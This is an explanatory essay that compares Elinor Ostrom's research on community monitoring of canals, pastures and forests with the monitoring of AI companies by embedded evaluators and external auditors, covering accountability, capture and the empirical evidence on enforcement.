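# Ostrom's Polycentric Governance and AI Oversight: Community Monitors Compared with External Audit

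## What do Ostrom's terms mean, and what counts as an embedded monitor?

Elinor Ostrom was an American political scientist at Indiana University who received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2009. She studied how people who share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal avoid ruining it. In the long-lasting cases she described in *Governing the Commons* (1990), including Spanish irrigation systems and Swiss mountain pastures, the users watched one another or relied on guards who answered to them. Outside authorities played little part in daily enforcement.

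Artificial intelligence raises a similar question about who should monitor whom. Outside auditors, evaluators working inside the companies, employees, rival developers and members of the public could each do some of the monitoring. People often call the evaluators inside companies "embedded", which makes them sound like Ostrom's farmers and guards. Whether they are actually similar depends on what her terms mean, and some of those terms have narrower meanings than they seem to.

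### Common-pool resources and Hardin's pasture

A common-pool resource is one that is difficult, though not impossible, to keep people from using, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, the second chapter of her 1990 book, Ostrom lists fishing grounds, groundwater basins, bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers among her examples. She distinguishes the resource system, which is a stock, from the units people take from it. The units are tons of fish for a fishing ground and processing time for a computer. A renewable stock survives as long as people take no more, on average, than the system replaces. Ostrom calls the people who take the units, including herders, irrigators and commuters, "appropriators", which in plain speech means "users".

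Krister Andersson and Ostrom (2007), in *An Analytical Agenda for the Study of Decentralized Resource Regimes*, sort goods by how easily a supplier can exclude people and by whether one person's use leaves less for others. Groceries are private goods because the shop can refuse a customer and the food runs out. A country club can also refuse people, but one member's use doesn't leave less for the others. National defence protects everyone and does not shrink with use. A common-pool resource runs out, like groceries, and is hard to exclude people from, like defence.

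The biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, argued that people who share such a resource will destroy it, concluding that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." His example is a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps the whole proceeds of its sale, which Hardin puts at nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the harm from the extra grazing, because all the herdsmen share it. If the damage is *c* and there are *n* herdsmen, the owner gains by adding the animal whenever *c*/*n* is less than 1, while the group as a whole loses whenever *c* is more than 1. With ten herdsmen and damage of 3, the owner gains 0.7 and the group loses 2. Every herdsman faces the same calculation for each further animal, so they all keep adding more.

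Readers drew two remedies from Hardin's argument. One camp wanted the state to take control of shared resources and limit their use by law. The other wanted to divide them into private property, so that each owner would suffer the full harm of overuse. Hardin supported private property for pastures, and coercive laws or taxes for polluted air and water, which nobody can fence. He also wrote that the only coercion he recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected, which is closer to Ostrom's position than his reputation suggests. Many of his followers were less careful, and Ostrom quotes advocates of each remedy who called theirs the "only" way. She observes that they cannot both be right. Both camps also assumed that outsiders had to impose the change because the users could not make it themselves.

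Physical conditions complicate private ownership. Rain may fall on one half of a divided meadow this year and on the other half next year, so each year one herder has spare grass and the other has none. Fish and groundwater move, so even if an owner has a right to catch or pump a certain quantity, the stock itself stays shared.

State control has a different weakness, which is that it depends on accurate monitoring. Ostrom shows this with a game in which two herders share a meadow. If both keep to their fair share, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore earns more by overgrazing, whatever the other does. A government agency that fines every overgrazer 2 solves the problem if it has perfect information, since overgrazing beside an honest neighbour then earns 9 and honesty earns 10. But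 suppose the agency judges each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time, so that it misses some cheats and fines some honest herders. Beside an honest neighbour, an honest herder now expects 9.4 and a cheat expects 9.6. Both herders cheat, and the fines leave them worse off than if there were no agency. If *p* is the chance of a correct judgement, honesty earns more only when 10 − 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 11 − 2*p*, which means that *p* must exceed 0.75.

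The exact threshold depends on the invented payoffs, but whatever the numbers, a penalty works only as well as the information behind it. Ostrom doubted that a distant official would often know enough about the time and place to set the right limits and catch the right people. She also pointed out that a regulator has to hire monitors and make sure they do their work. She offered one more option, in which the herders negotiate their own contract and pay a private enforcer, much as professional sports leagues pay for their own referees. She listed ways this could fail, including the herders misjudging how many animals the meadow can feed.

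### Why would anyone volunteer to watch?

Self-government of this kind seemed impossible to many theorists, mainly because of the problem of monitoring. A rule is easier to agree to than to keep in a drought, when stolen water would save the crop. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, Ostrom compares the return from complying (*C*) with the return from breaking the rule (*B*) minus the sanction (*S*). *B* is often greater than *C*. The user has reason to comply only if *C* is greater than *B* − *S*, and *S* is zero if nobody notices the theft.

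Someone has to monitor the users, but monitoring takes time and makes enemies, and its benefits go to every user, including those who don't help. Each person would therefore prefer that someone else did it. This is the second-order free-rider problem, which adds to the first-order problem of people overusing the resource or skipping their share of the upkeep. Ostrom takes the point from the social theorist Jon Elster, who asked why a selfish worker would ostracise a colleague for refusing to join the union. Rewarding the people who punish does not solve the problem, because someone must then provide the rewards, and each person would again prefer that someone else did.

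The owner of a private firm keeps whatever profit is left after paying everyone, and so has a reason to check that people work. A ruler who lives on taxes has a similar reason to check that subjects obey. A group of equals has nobody in that position. Theorists often assumed an outside enforcer instead, which Ostrom called "at times a sleight-of-hand solution" because they seldom explained why the enforcer would bother to watch. Her objection applies to any external audit, because an inspector, like a farmer, needs a reason to look hard.

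Without monitoring, promises to keep the rules are not credible, which leaves little point in proposing rules. Yet Ostrom had studied cases in which users wrote rules, kept them and monitored one another. She concluded that monitoring must be less burdensome than theorists had supposed, or more rewarding for the individual monitor, or both.

### The eight design principles

Ostrom at first hoped to find specific rules that successful groups shared. The rules varied too much from place to place, so she looked for broader regularities, which she called "design principles". Her list follows.

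1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone can tell who has the right to use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. **Fit with local conditions.** Limits on when, where, how and how much people take suit the place and match the labour, materials or money that users contribute.
3. **Collective choice.** Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring.** Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users.
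5. **Graduated sanctions.** Rule-breakers are likely to face penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, from other users, from officials who answer to the users, or from both.
6. **Conflict resolution.** Users and their officials can take disputes to a local forum quickly and cheaply.
7. **The right to organise.** Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to create their own institutions.
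8. **Nested enterprises.** Where the resource is part of a larger system, people organise its use, monitoring, enforcement and governance in several layers.

Ostrom's fourth principle requires monitors who "actively audit" the condition of the resource and the behaviour of the people who use it (the appropriators), and who "are accountable to the appropriators or are the appropriators". A monitor can therefore be a complete stranger, provided that the users can hold the stranger to account. In the cases with formal guards, the users could easily dismiss a guard they caught slacking, and they continued to watch both the guards and one another.

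In 1990 Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and declined to say that a group must satisfy every one to last. The principles describe what durable institutions had in common, but this does not prove that any one principle caused their success.

### Polycentric governance

The eighth principle leads to polycentricity, the wider idea in which Elinor Ostrom placed her work on shared resources. The idea began with American cities. Around 1960 many reformers regarded a metropolitan area with dozens of separate governments as a mess and wanted to merge them under one dominant centre. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called that ideal "Gargantua" and questioned it. Vincent Ostrom was Elinor Ostrom's husband and close colleague. The three proposed calling the existing pattern "polycentric", meaning that it had many centres of decision-making that were formally independent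 of one another. Whether the centres worked together as a system had to be determined case by case. They did so to the extent that they took one another into account by competing, making contracts, cooperating, or taking disputes to a central body that could settle them.

Elinor Ostrom adopted this definition in her Nobel lecture, and Baldwin (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, notes that she put the phrase "polycentric governance" in the lecture's subtitle. Michael McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, adds that the centres' responsibilities overlap, a feature later writers stress. Polycentric governance is therefore governance by several decision-making centres that are formally independent, have overlapping responsibilities, and take account of one another.

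Giving power to local people does not by itself produce good results. Andersson and Ostrom describe two Bolivian municipalities, some 200 miles apart, after a national reform in the 1990s gave local governments more authority. In San Rafael, the mayor created a 220,000-hectare forest reserve and a system for monitoring it, and the leader of a formerly illegal logging group went into legitimate business. In Samaipata, the new powers mostly strengthened an elite with ties to tourism, which spent the money on the town and neglected the rural poor. Two cases are weak evidence, but they also cite wider studies with equally mixed results. Local groups may never organise, may fall under a local tyrant, or may lack the scientific knowledge to understand what is happening to their resource. Andersson and Ostrom therefore reject both full decentralisation and full centralisation, and look for institutions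 at other levels that can step in when one level fails.

Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, describes a polycentric system as one in which many officials hold limited powers to make, enforce and change the law, and are themselves bound by it. He contrasts this with a system in which one office holds the final monopoly of legitimate force. He insisted that laws never enforce themselves, and he admitted that the 1961 article had neglected the general rules within which the separate centres act. Later theorists made those rules part of the definition. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, write that the many centres operate under "an overarching set of rules". An AI industry in which every company wrote and checked its own rules, with no common law and no reason to listen to anyone else, would have many centres but would not meet this definition.

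The arrangement has a drawback for oversight. McGinnis warns that when many bodies share responsibility, citizens may struggle to tell which official to blame for a bad result, and poor performers may keep their posts.

### Access and accountability

"Embedded" can refer to where a monitor works and what the monitor can see, or to who appoints and pays the monitor and can dismiss the monitor for doing the job badly. A community monitor, in the sense that matches Ostrom's fourth principle, either belongs to the group being monitored or works for that group and can be dismissed by it. An external monitor is appointed by a body outside the group and answers to that body. Both definitions are based on accountability, so either kind of monitor may work close to the activity or far from it.

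| Monitor | Position and access | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss? | Community monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer at the canal | Inside the activity; sees the neighbours' use of water while irrigating | No employer; answers to the other farmers as a fellow user | Yes |
| A guard hired by the farmers | Comes round on patrol | The farmers | Yes |
| An evaluator admitted by an AI company | Inside the company, with access close to an employee's | An outside organisation, though the company controls admission | No |
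| A government inspector | Visits from outside, with whatever access the law provides | A government | No |

The guard and the inspector may see the same broken gate on the same stretch of canal, but different people can sack them. The farmer and the embedded AI evaluator both have a view from inside, but they have little else in common. The evaluator belongs to an outside organisation, does not build or sell the company's models, and does not owe the job to the company's staff. This is not what Ostrom meant by a monitor accountable to users.

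The company still has some power over such an evaluator. It decides whether to grant access, and an agreement may give it a redaction right, which is a contractual power to remove information from the evaluator's public report. This power should not be confused with the accountability in the fourth principle. A farmer who helps choose a canal guard might steal water one week and lose water to a thief the next. Farmers as a group therefore suffer if their guard is lazy, and their power to dismiss the guard protects them all by keeping the guard diligent. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people outside the company that built it. A company that removed a troublesome evaluator might save itself money and embarrassment while leaving those people less protected. The threat of removal could therefore make an evaluator timid and lead to capture, in which a monitor comes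 to serve the interests of those it monitors.

A company's own safety staff come closer to Ostrom's model, at least in form, since they belong to the organisation they watch. So would an inspector hired jointly by several rival developers, or one who answered to the people affected by the models. Each of these depends on a different answer to who the "users" are, which is clear from a canal's layout but not from an AI model. If farmers' guards do better than state inspectors, the reason may be what the guards can see, who can dismiss them, or both. An embedded evaluator shares only the advantage in what they can see.

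## How does monitoring by resource users work?

Ostrom had suggested that users could monitor one another only if the work was less burdensome, or more rewarding, than theorists supposed. In the third chapter of *Governing the Commons*, she argues that it is both. Her evidence comes from other scholars' accounts of irrigation canals in eastern Spain and the Philippines, mountain pastures in Switzerland and village commons in Japan. She chose these places because their institutions had lasted for centuries while others had failed. The cases can therefore show how successful monitoring by users works, but not how often groups achieve it.

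### Watching while waiting for water

The land around Valencia gets too little rain for intensive farming, so farmers irrigate it from the River Turia through canals that are centuries old. Spaniards call such an irrigated district a *huerta*. When the river is low, as it usually is, the water passes from farm to farm along each channel in a fixed order. When it reaches a farm, the farmer opens the gate and takes as much as the crops need, but may not waste any. A farmer who isn't ready has to wait for the next rotation.

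Farmers who take turns using an irrigation canal can't tell exactly when their water will arrive, because that depends on how much the farmers ahead take. As their turn approaches, they work in the fields beside the canal, where they can easily see what the farmer ahead is doing. The farmer with the water would like to keep the gate open a little longer, and the next would like to start a little early, but each stops the other by being there. Neither spends extra time on monitoring, which Ostrom describes as a by-product of their wish to use their own turns fully. This mostly removes the second-order free-rider problem at the gate, because watching takes almost no effort and the person who gains most from catching a thief, the next farmer in line, is already there.

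In Murcia and Orihuela, where water is scarcer than in Valencia, each farmer has a fixed period for irrigating. Anyone with a clock can spot an overrun, whereas a Valencian farmer has to judge whether a neighbour is still irrigating or has begun to waste water.

Rules can also make monitoring easier. In Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais, a regulation of 1517 forbade citizens to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Extra cows would be hard to hide because all the animals go to the same herdsmen and the village has to count them immediately anyway, to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. For timber, the village forester marks the trees, and teams from the households cut them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks. A lottery then assigns the stacks, so a team that made one too small might end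 up with it. Nobody may cut trees from the communal forest at any other time.

The Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, which the political scientist Margaret McKean studied, opened their common mountain land only on set days, so anyone found there on another day was plainly breaking the rules. When one village opened its reserve of winter fodder, an adult from each household joined a line that moved forward in step, cutting the grass. The line kept people clear of one another's sickles and everyone in view.

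Alicante, south of Valencia, relied more on bookkeeping. Farmers there held tradable tickets for water, each worth anything from an hour to a third of a minute. Employees called ditch-riders opened and closed every farm's gate, and had to hand in tickets that matched the water they delivered. Another employee accounted for the water before it reached the ditch-riders. The irrigation community listed on a board outside a tavern who had received water in the last rotation and how much. Arthur Maass, who studied these canals in the twentieth century, found that the hours of water released very closely matched the hours of tickets collected. This system resembles a financial audit more than neighbours watching each other, although the auditors worked for the irrigation community.

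### Paying the guards and watching them

A thief may come when no neighbour is around, so many of these communities also employed guards and gave them a reason to be diligent. The official who enforced Törbel's cow rule kept half of the fines. Most of the Japanese villages hired "detectives" who patrolled the commons daily on horseback, in pairs, and could demand cash and sake from the people they caught. Some villages considered this one of the most prestigious jobs for a young man. Ostrom adds that an ordinary user who catches an offender also gains standing, while the offender loses it.

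Paying guards from fines has a weakness, because the guards then need some people to break the rules. The Japanese detectives expected more trespassing in the days just before the mountain opened, and they collected plenty of sake from the people they caught. In some other systems, users pay their guards a share of the harvest at the end of the year, which gives the guards more reason to prevent theft than to profit from it.

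Users also watch the guards. A Valencian farmer waiting for water can see both the neighbours and the ditch-riders at work. The farmers on each canal elect its head, the syndic, who supervises the ditch-riders and must own and farm land on the canal. A syndic who allocates water unfairly can lose the job. Anyone with a complaint against a syndic, a ditch-rider or another farmer can take it to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that meets every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral. The syndics of seven canals hear the case in public, without lawyers, and decide it at once. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

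Several people watch the same stretch of canal, so one negligent guard does not make the whole system fail. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, even the guards were tempted to break the dikes and take water. All the adult men then patrolled together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over.

### The fine books of Castellón

The best figures on offences come from Castellón, a huerta organised much like Valencia's, whose fine books survive for 1443 and 1486. The historian Thomas Glick counted 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers started the rest. About 42 per cent of the fines were for trying to get water the farmer had no right to, and the rest were for harming others, such as by flooding a road or a fallow field. About two-thirds of those fined in a year appeared in the book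 only once. Among the repeat offenders, 41 per cent had two entries and 12 per cent had more than five.

Ostrom used these records to estimate how often farmers stole water. Castellón had about 1,000 households. If a rotation took two weeks, each household had about 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 in all. The books record about 200 illegal takings a year, or 0.8 per cent of them. The guards must have missed some, but Ostrom points out that even four times the recorded rate, or 3.2 per cent, would mean remarkable compliance.

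That is a reasonable reading, but nobody knows how many thefts went unseen. If guards and neighbours caught only one in ten, the true rate would be 8 per cent. The figure of one chance per rotation is also a guess. We also can't assume that Valencia was like Castellón, because Glick told Ostrom that Valencia's weekly court reflected a greater demand for water and stiffer penalties.

The rules allowed high fines, but officials usually charged a few pennies at most, and they varied the amount with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the farmer's ability to pay. Glick thought that this made a rigid rotation more flexible, because a farmer who badly needed water could take it and pay the fine. Someone who cheated on a large scale or defied the ditch-rider ended up in the king's court, so outside authority backed the small fines.

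Penalties in the Japanese villages rose in the same way. A detective might settle an occasional offence quietly. Villages also confiscated the illegal harvest and the offender's tools and horses, and charged a fine to return the tools and horses. In the worst cases they ostracised or banished offenders. One former detective in Hirano recalled finding thirty intruders on the closed commons, including the heads of leading households. The intruders needed poles for their vegetable plots and thought the village headman had set the opening day too late. They donated to the village school instead of paying the usual penalty of sake.

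Ostrom sees a practical reason for leniency, which is that harshly punishing someone who normally keeps the rules but is desperate this year causes resentment and may make that person less willing to comply in future. The neighbours who decide the penalty also know they could be in the same position next year.

### How large must a fine be?

A simple calculation shows why small fines can work when detection is likely. Suppose that a user cares only about money and keeps whatever he steals, even if someone catches him. He complies when

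*p* × *F* ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from cheating. If the user has to give up the stolen water when caught, he gains only when nobody notices, and the condition becomes *p* × *F* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *G*. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Neighbour at the gate | Visiting inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | 10 | 10 |
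| Chance of detection | 90% | 10% |
| Fine needed if the thief keeps the water | About 11 | 100 |
| Fine needed if the thief loses the water when caught | About 1 | 90 |

The inspector needs a fine nine times as large as the neighbour does. A fine of 100 for a theft worth 10 might ruin a small farmer. Officials might hesitate to impose it, and it would greatly harm anyone they wrongly accused. If the thief also forfeits the water, as in the Japanese villages, the inspector's fine must be about eighty times as large as the neighbour's, because confiscation helps a watchful neighbour far more than an inspector who is seldom there.

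This calculation does not depend on who employs the monitor. An inspector who stood at the gate all day and caught 90 per cent of thefts could rely on the same small fine as the neighbour. Accountability still matters, because somebody has to make sure that the monitor stays alert and reports what happens.

### Keeping the rules while others keep them

A fine of a few pennies was probably too small to deter a farmer whose crop was failing, even one who was almost certain to be caught. To explain why most people complied anyway, Ostrom borrowed the idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had studied taxpayers. Most people pay their taxes without being forced, but only while they believe that the government is keeping its side of the bargain and that other people are paying too. Coercing the few who refuse reassures the others that nobody is taking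 advantage of them.

Ostrom thought that the users of a canal or pasture make a similar conditional commitment. Each is willing to follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others do the same. Each therefore needs to know what the others are doing, and monitoring provides that information. On Ostrom's account, someone who goes on patrol and finds no offenders learns that the neighbours are complying and that it is safe to go on complying too. Earlier theorists had assumed that such a patrol was wasted effort. Even an offender who is caught learns that the next person who tries it will probably be caught as well.

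This gives users a private reason to monitor, but a weaker one than the farmer has at the gate. Users can learn much from gossip or the Thursday court without going on patrol, so they are still somewhat tempted to leave the work to others. If monitoring reveals that many of their neighbours cheat repeatedly, users also lose their own reason to comply. Ostrom recognised this danger and expected users to respond with heavier penalties for repeat offenders.

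In some earlier models of cooperation, a single violation leads everyone else to stop cooperating for good. Real communities tolerated more. During the 1930s depression, almost everyone in one village that McKean studied knew that almost everyone else was sneaking into the commons at night and cutting trees above the permitted size. The inspectors said nothing, because they sympathised and thought the trouble would pass. The offenders stole only what they desperately needed, and the commons survived. People evidently cared about why their neighbours were cheating as well as how many were doing it. Ostrom concluded that the tolerable level of cheating varies with place and circumstances. That is plausible, but it means her theory cannot predict how much cheating will make cooperation collapse.

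### What has to be true for this to work

Canals and pastures have several features that suit this kind of monitoring. People who are already nearby can see offences, and they suffer when others cheat. Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* (2000) lists factors that make self-government more likely, including reliable, easily obtained signs of the resource's condition and an area small enough for users to know well. Ostrom also thought it important that users depend on the resource for much of their living.

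Resource users must also expect to deal with one another again. In the 1990 cases, families farmed the same land year after year and expected their grandchildren to inherit it, so a reputation for honesty was worth more than an extra hour of water. Finally, a first offence must do little enough harm that the community can safely respond mildly. In Shiwa, one broken dike in a drought could do serious damage, so the men could not wait to see who would offend twice. It is much less clear that AI development meets these conditions.

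The cost of monitoring also affects whether a group makes rules at all. Ostrom sets this out as a comparison that each user makes. The user's gain from new rules, *D*, is the benefit expected under them minus the benefit under the old ones. The user supports the change only if

*D* > *C*₁ + *C*₂ + *C*₃,

where *C*₁ is the cost of negotiating the rules, *C*₂ is the short-term cost of changing how one uses the resource, and *C*₃ is the long-term cost of monitoring and maintaining the system. Take a user who would gain 20, and who would spend 6 on negotiating and 4 on adapting. If monitoring costs 5, the total is 15 and the user supports the rules. If it costs 15, the total is 25 and the user prefers to leave things as they are.

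However, a coalition with enough power can adopt rules that favour its own members and leave everyone else worse off. Ostrom expected such rules to cost much more to enforce than rules that benefit most people.

### The dispute over the huertas

Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, points out that Ostrom's account of the Spanish huertas combined Glick's work on the Middle Ages with Maass's work on the twentieth century, so she had little information about the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries. He agrees that irrigators had a great deal of local autonomy, which kings and governments were content to leave them, but he disputes her picture of peasants governing themselves democratically.

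The members of an irrigation community were the owners of irrigated land, who were often not the people farming it. Around Valencia, landlords came to lease out more than three-quarters of the farmland, and their tenants had no vote. Small boards drawn from the urban elite made the important decisions, including how severely to punish offences, and general assemblies mostly approved what the boards had decided. On the canal at Alzira, rules of 1620 gave every landowner a vote in the assembly, however small the holding, but a few families in the town councils kept control of the offices. In 1767 King Charles III complained that these officials were ordering canal cleanings at the wrong times, and sometimes unnecessarily, to claim more daily allowances.

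Ostrom's own account contains a hint of the same problem. A farmer in Alicante needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly and 3.6 to serve on the executive commission, yet 63 per cent of the farms there were smaller than one hectare.

Peris-Albentosa also thinks Ostrom played down conflict. He describes violent disputes over water and argues that the need to settle them led to some of the most useful reforms. He thinks the communities deserve their reputation because they kept finding new agreements.

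Garrido (2012), in *Ampliación del regadío, regulación institucional y sostenibilidad en las huertas tradicionales*, likewise calls Ostrom's view of the huertas somewhat idealised. He writes that in the great majority of irrigation communities, town authorities, not the irrigators, drew up the rules for sharing water, which conflicts with her principle of collective choice. *Las instituciones de riego en la España del este* (2011) checks all eight of her principles against the huertas and finds that some were sometimes missing, although her theory still helps to explain how the communities worked.

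Garrido's research suggests that theft may also have been rare in Castellón because irrigated land was limited. He notes that irrigators often steal water when it is extremely scarce, and argues that communities tried to avoid this by refusing to extend irrigation to new land. In 1346 Castellón and three neighbouring communities agreed to irrigate no more than 9,000 hectares between them, a total they did not reach until the middle of the nineteenth century. The farmers in the fine books therefore probably had more water per hectare than their successors. Some of their good behaviour may have come from having less temptation to steal rather than from the guards.

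The historians' criticism does little to weaken the idea of by-product monitoring. A tenant without a vote still lost water when the farmer upstream kept the gate open too long, and so had good reason to watch. Peris-Albentosa himself accepts that local control made supervision quick and cheap, and that fines were usually low and proportionate to the offence. The Castellón records also date from the fifteenth century, probably within the period when he thinks peasants made up most of the membership.

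The evidence also lends some support to conditional compliance. Peris-Albentosa traces the worst conflicts in dry years to users who felt that others were getting more than their fair share, which is when Ostrom's theory would predict that people stop cooperating.

This weakens the case for accountability more, because an eighteenth-century tenant near Valencia could watch the guard but could not vote to replace the officials who employed him. The guard was a community monitor for the landowners and, in effect, an external monitor for the tenants. Leniency also looks less benign if a local elite decided who deserved it. The canals lasted for generations while many of the people irrigating from them had no say in who guarded the water, so the canals' survival is poor evidence that accountability to all users kept the guards honest.

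## Are resources in better condition where users do the monitoring?

To find out whether monitoring by users helps a resource survive, researchers have to compare many places, including some where the resource is in poor condition, and not just long-lasting successes like the huertas. Ostrom, her colleagues and several other groups have since done this for canals and forests, and most found that resources are in better condition where users monitor them.

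That result could support three claims of very different strength: that monitoring matters, whoever does it; that forests whose users patrol them regularly do better than forests whose users seldom do; and, most strongly, that local monitors do better than outside ones. A correlation between village patrols and healthy trees can't establish the third claim unless somebody has also studied forests guarded by a forestry department, though people often treat it as proof that villagers guard forests better than the department would.

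### Regular enforcement and forest condition

Much of the forest evidence comes from one research network, the International Forestry Resources and Institutions programme, which Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University began building in 1992. Its teams use the same ten questionnaires in every country to record the state of a forest, who uses it and what rules they follow. Gibson, Williams and Ostrom used its data on 178 groups of forest users in about a dozen countries to argue that a forest cannot do well for long unless somebody regularly monitors its users and punishes those who break the rules.

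They asked how often each group did this (never, occasionally, seasonally or all year round) and divided the groups into sporadic and regular enforcers. The outcome was the group's own judgement of how its forest had changed over time. They then checked whether enforcement still made a difference among groups that were alike in how much their members cooperated in the forest ("social capital"), in how far they depended on it for food, fodder, timber and firewood, or in whether they had meetings and officials. The percentages below come from their counts, which cover fewer than 178 groups because some data were missing.

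| Type of group | Good forest outcome, sporadic enforcement | Good forest outcome, regular enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Low social capital | 19 of 60 (32%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| High social capital | 6 of 28 (21%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Low dependence on the forest | 7 of 24 (29%) | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| High dependence on the forest | 17 of 61 (28%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| No formal organisation | 11 of 67 (16%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
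| Formal organisation | 14 of 25 (56%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |

Groups that enforced rules regularly did better in every row, and the difference is statistically significant in all but the last. Gibson and colleagues concluded that enforcement "dominates all other factors", but their counts don't support so strong a claim. Among the groups that enforced rules only sporadically, 56 per cent of those with meetings and officials had good outcomes, compared with 16 per cent of those without. Being organised seems to have mattered at least as much as patrolling. When the researchers put all four factors into one regression, they had complete data for only 71 groups, and none was statistically significant, although enforcement came closest.

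People who monitor a forest may overrate its condition, but this is less of a worry because Ostrom later reported that the correlation held when a forester rated the density of the trees. A more basic limitation is that the study supports the claim that monitoring matters but provides little evidence about who should do it. About a fifth of the "user groups" were official bodies such as forestry agencies, and the researchers did not separate them from the villagers. They acknowledged that they had not settled what mix of local and official enforcement works best.

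*Patterns of Loss and Regeneration of Tropical Dry Forest in Madagascar* finds a similar pattern when comparing areas less than 50 kilometres apart. The forest shrank fastest where anyone could use it and property rights were insecure, even though few people lived there and markets were far away. It was stable or growing back where people had clear rights and enforced their rules. Population density and access to markets therefore can't fully explain the losses.

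### More local enforcement or less

Chhatre and Agrawal (2008), in *Forest commons and local enforcement*, looked more directly at enforcement by local people. They took 152 forests in nine countries from the same international database and asked users, guards and forestry specialists how each had changed over the previous five years. Forty-seven per cent had degraded, 37 per cent had regenerated and the rest stayed about the same. The researchers rated local enforcement from 0 (none) to 5 (strict) and estimated how the chance of each outcome varied with that rating, holding constant factors such as forest size and the number of users.

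Forests with stricter enforcement were more likely to regenerate and less likely to degrade. Where people took much of their firewood from the forest, the chance of regeneration was more than 60 per cent with strict enforcement and less than 20 per cent with none. Enforcement was also more effective where users had planted saplings or cleared debris. At a moderate level of enforcement, these forests had a more than 50 per cent chance of regenerating, compared with 25 per cent for forests without such work.

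Larger forests were more likely to have degraded, and Chhatre and Agrawal suggest that a small group can't keep a close watch on several thousand hectares. They warn advocates of common property to take this seriously. Where nobody enforced the rules, the chance of regeneration fell as the forest's commercial value rose. Where enforcement was strict, the chance rose with value at first and fell only for the most valuable forests.

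Their scale measures "successful" enforcement, so an interviewer who hears that the trees are growing back may conclude that enforcement has succeeded. The rating would then partly reflect the outcome itself. The analysis also compares higher levels of local enforcement with lower levels, so it doesn't show how the same forests would have fared under outside guards.

Written rules are a poor guide to enforcement. Rucha Ghate and Harini Nagendra (2005) compared three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra, all of which had graduated sanctions in their rules. Only one managed its forest successfully. According to *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas 2009), it was also the only one that applied the penalties strictly. A committee of villagers voted on the amounts, and officials of the forest association collected them. Three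 communities are too few to establish a general rule, but a researcher who read only their rulebooks would have found no difference between the successful community and the other two.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld studied what sort of people do the monitoring in 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. They used an experiment to identify conditional cooperators, who contribute to a common good if others do, and a survey to find out how much monitoring people did. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had better forests. The researchers concluded that monitoring, which takes time and effort, was one of the main ways conditional cooperators kept others cooperating.

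This fits Ostrom's account of conditional compliance. But cooperative people may also cut fewer trees whether or not anyone is patrolling. Their restraint would then partly explain why the forest is healthy, and a company or ministry that copied the patrols without such people might see less benefit. A later paper by Rustagi, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, gives some support to this worry, since groups did best when they had both formal rules and cooperative values.

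### Did the guards come before the good forest?

None of these studies assigned monitors at random, so while monitoring may affect a forest's condition, the condition may also affect whether people monitor it. Gibson and colleagues acknowledged that their model was "haunted by endogeneity", because research teams had made few return visits and could not tell whether the rules or the forest condition came first.

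The clearest example is Agrawal and Chhatre's (2006) study of 95 village-managed forests in Himachal Pradesh, in the Indian Himalaya, *Explaining Success on the Commons*. They scored each forest from 1 to 5 by averaging the ratings of upper-caste and lower-caste men and women, a forest department guard and their own investigators. Other things being equal, forests with hired guards scored 1.2 points lower than those without, although Agrawal and Chhatre had expected them to score higher.

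Agrawal and Chhatre suggest that villagers hired guards because the forest was in poor condition, or because they thought they could improve it. They do not think the guards harmed the trees. Suppose, as an invented example, that a guard raises a forest's score by half a point, but villages hire one only when the score has fallen to 2, while the other forests average 3.3. A survey would then find the guarded forests at 2.5, which is 0.8 points below the rest, even though every guard had improved the forest.

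This explanation is sensible, but if a positive correlation is taken as evidence that guards work and a negative one as evidence that villagers respond to damage, no result could count against guards. Other researchers have found positive correlations. Arun Agrawal and Gautam Yadama found that forests in Kumaon, also in the Indian Himalaya, were in better condition where communities hired guards for more months of the year, and Pranab Bardhan found more cooperation on irrigation systems that had a guard. Those results may overstate how effective guards are. Users have little reason to pay for monitoring in a forest that has already lost its trees, so guards could be more common where forests were already healthy.

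Chhatre and Agrawal's nine-country study avoids part of this problem by measuring change over five years instead of condition at one moment. A forest that was always lush doesn't count as a success for staying lush. But villagers may be more willing to patrol when they see the trees coming back, so the recovery could still be leading to the monitoring.

Groups that monitor may also differ from other groups in other ways. Researchers usually respond by controlling for as many differences as possible. The Himalayan study controlled for two dozen, and physical ones mattered a good deal, with forests on the moister north-facing slopes scoring about 0.7 points higher than others. A study that left out slope direction could easily attribute the effect of moisture to monitoring. Property rights raise a similar problem. Eric Coleman and Brian Steed found that users with a right to harvest from a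 forest were more likely to monitor it, but such a right may also give people a reason to look after the trees in other ways.

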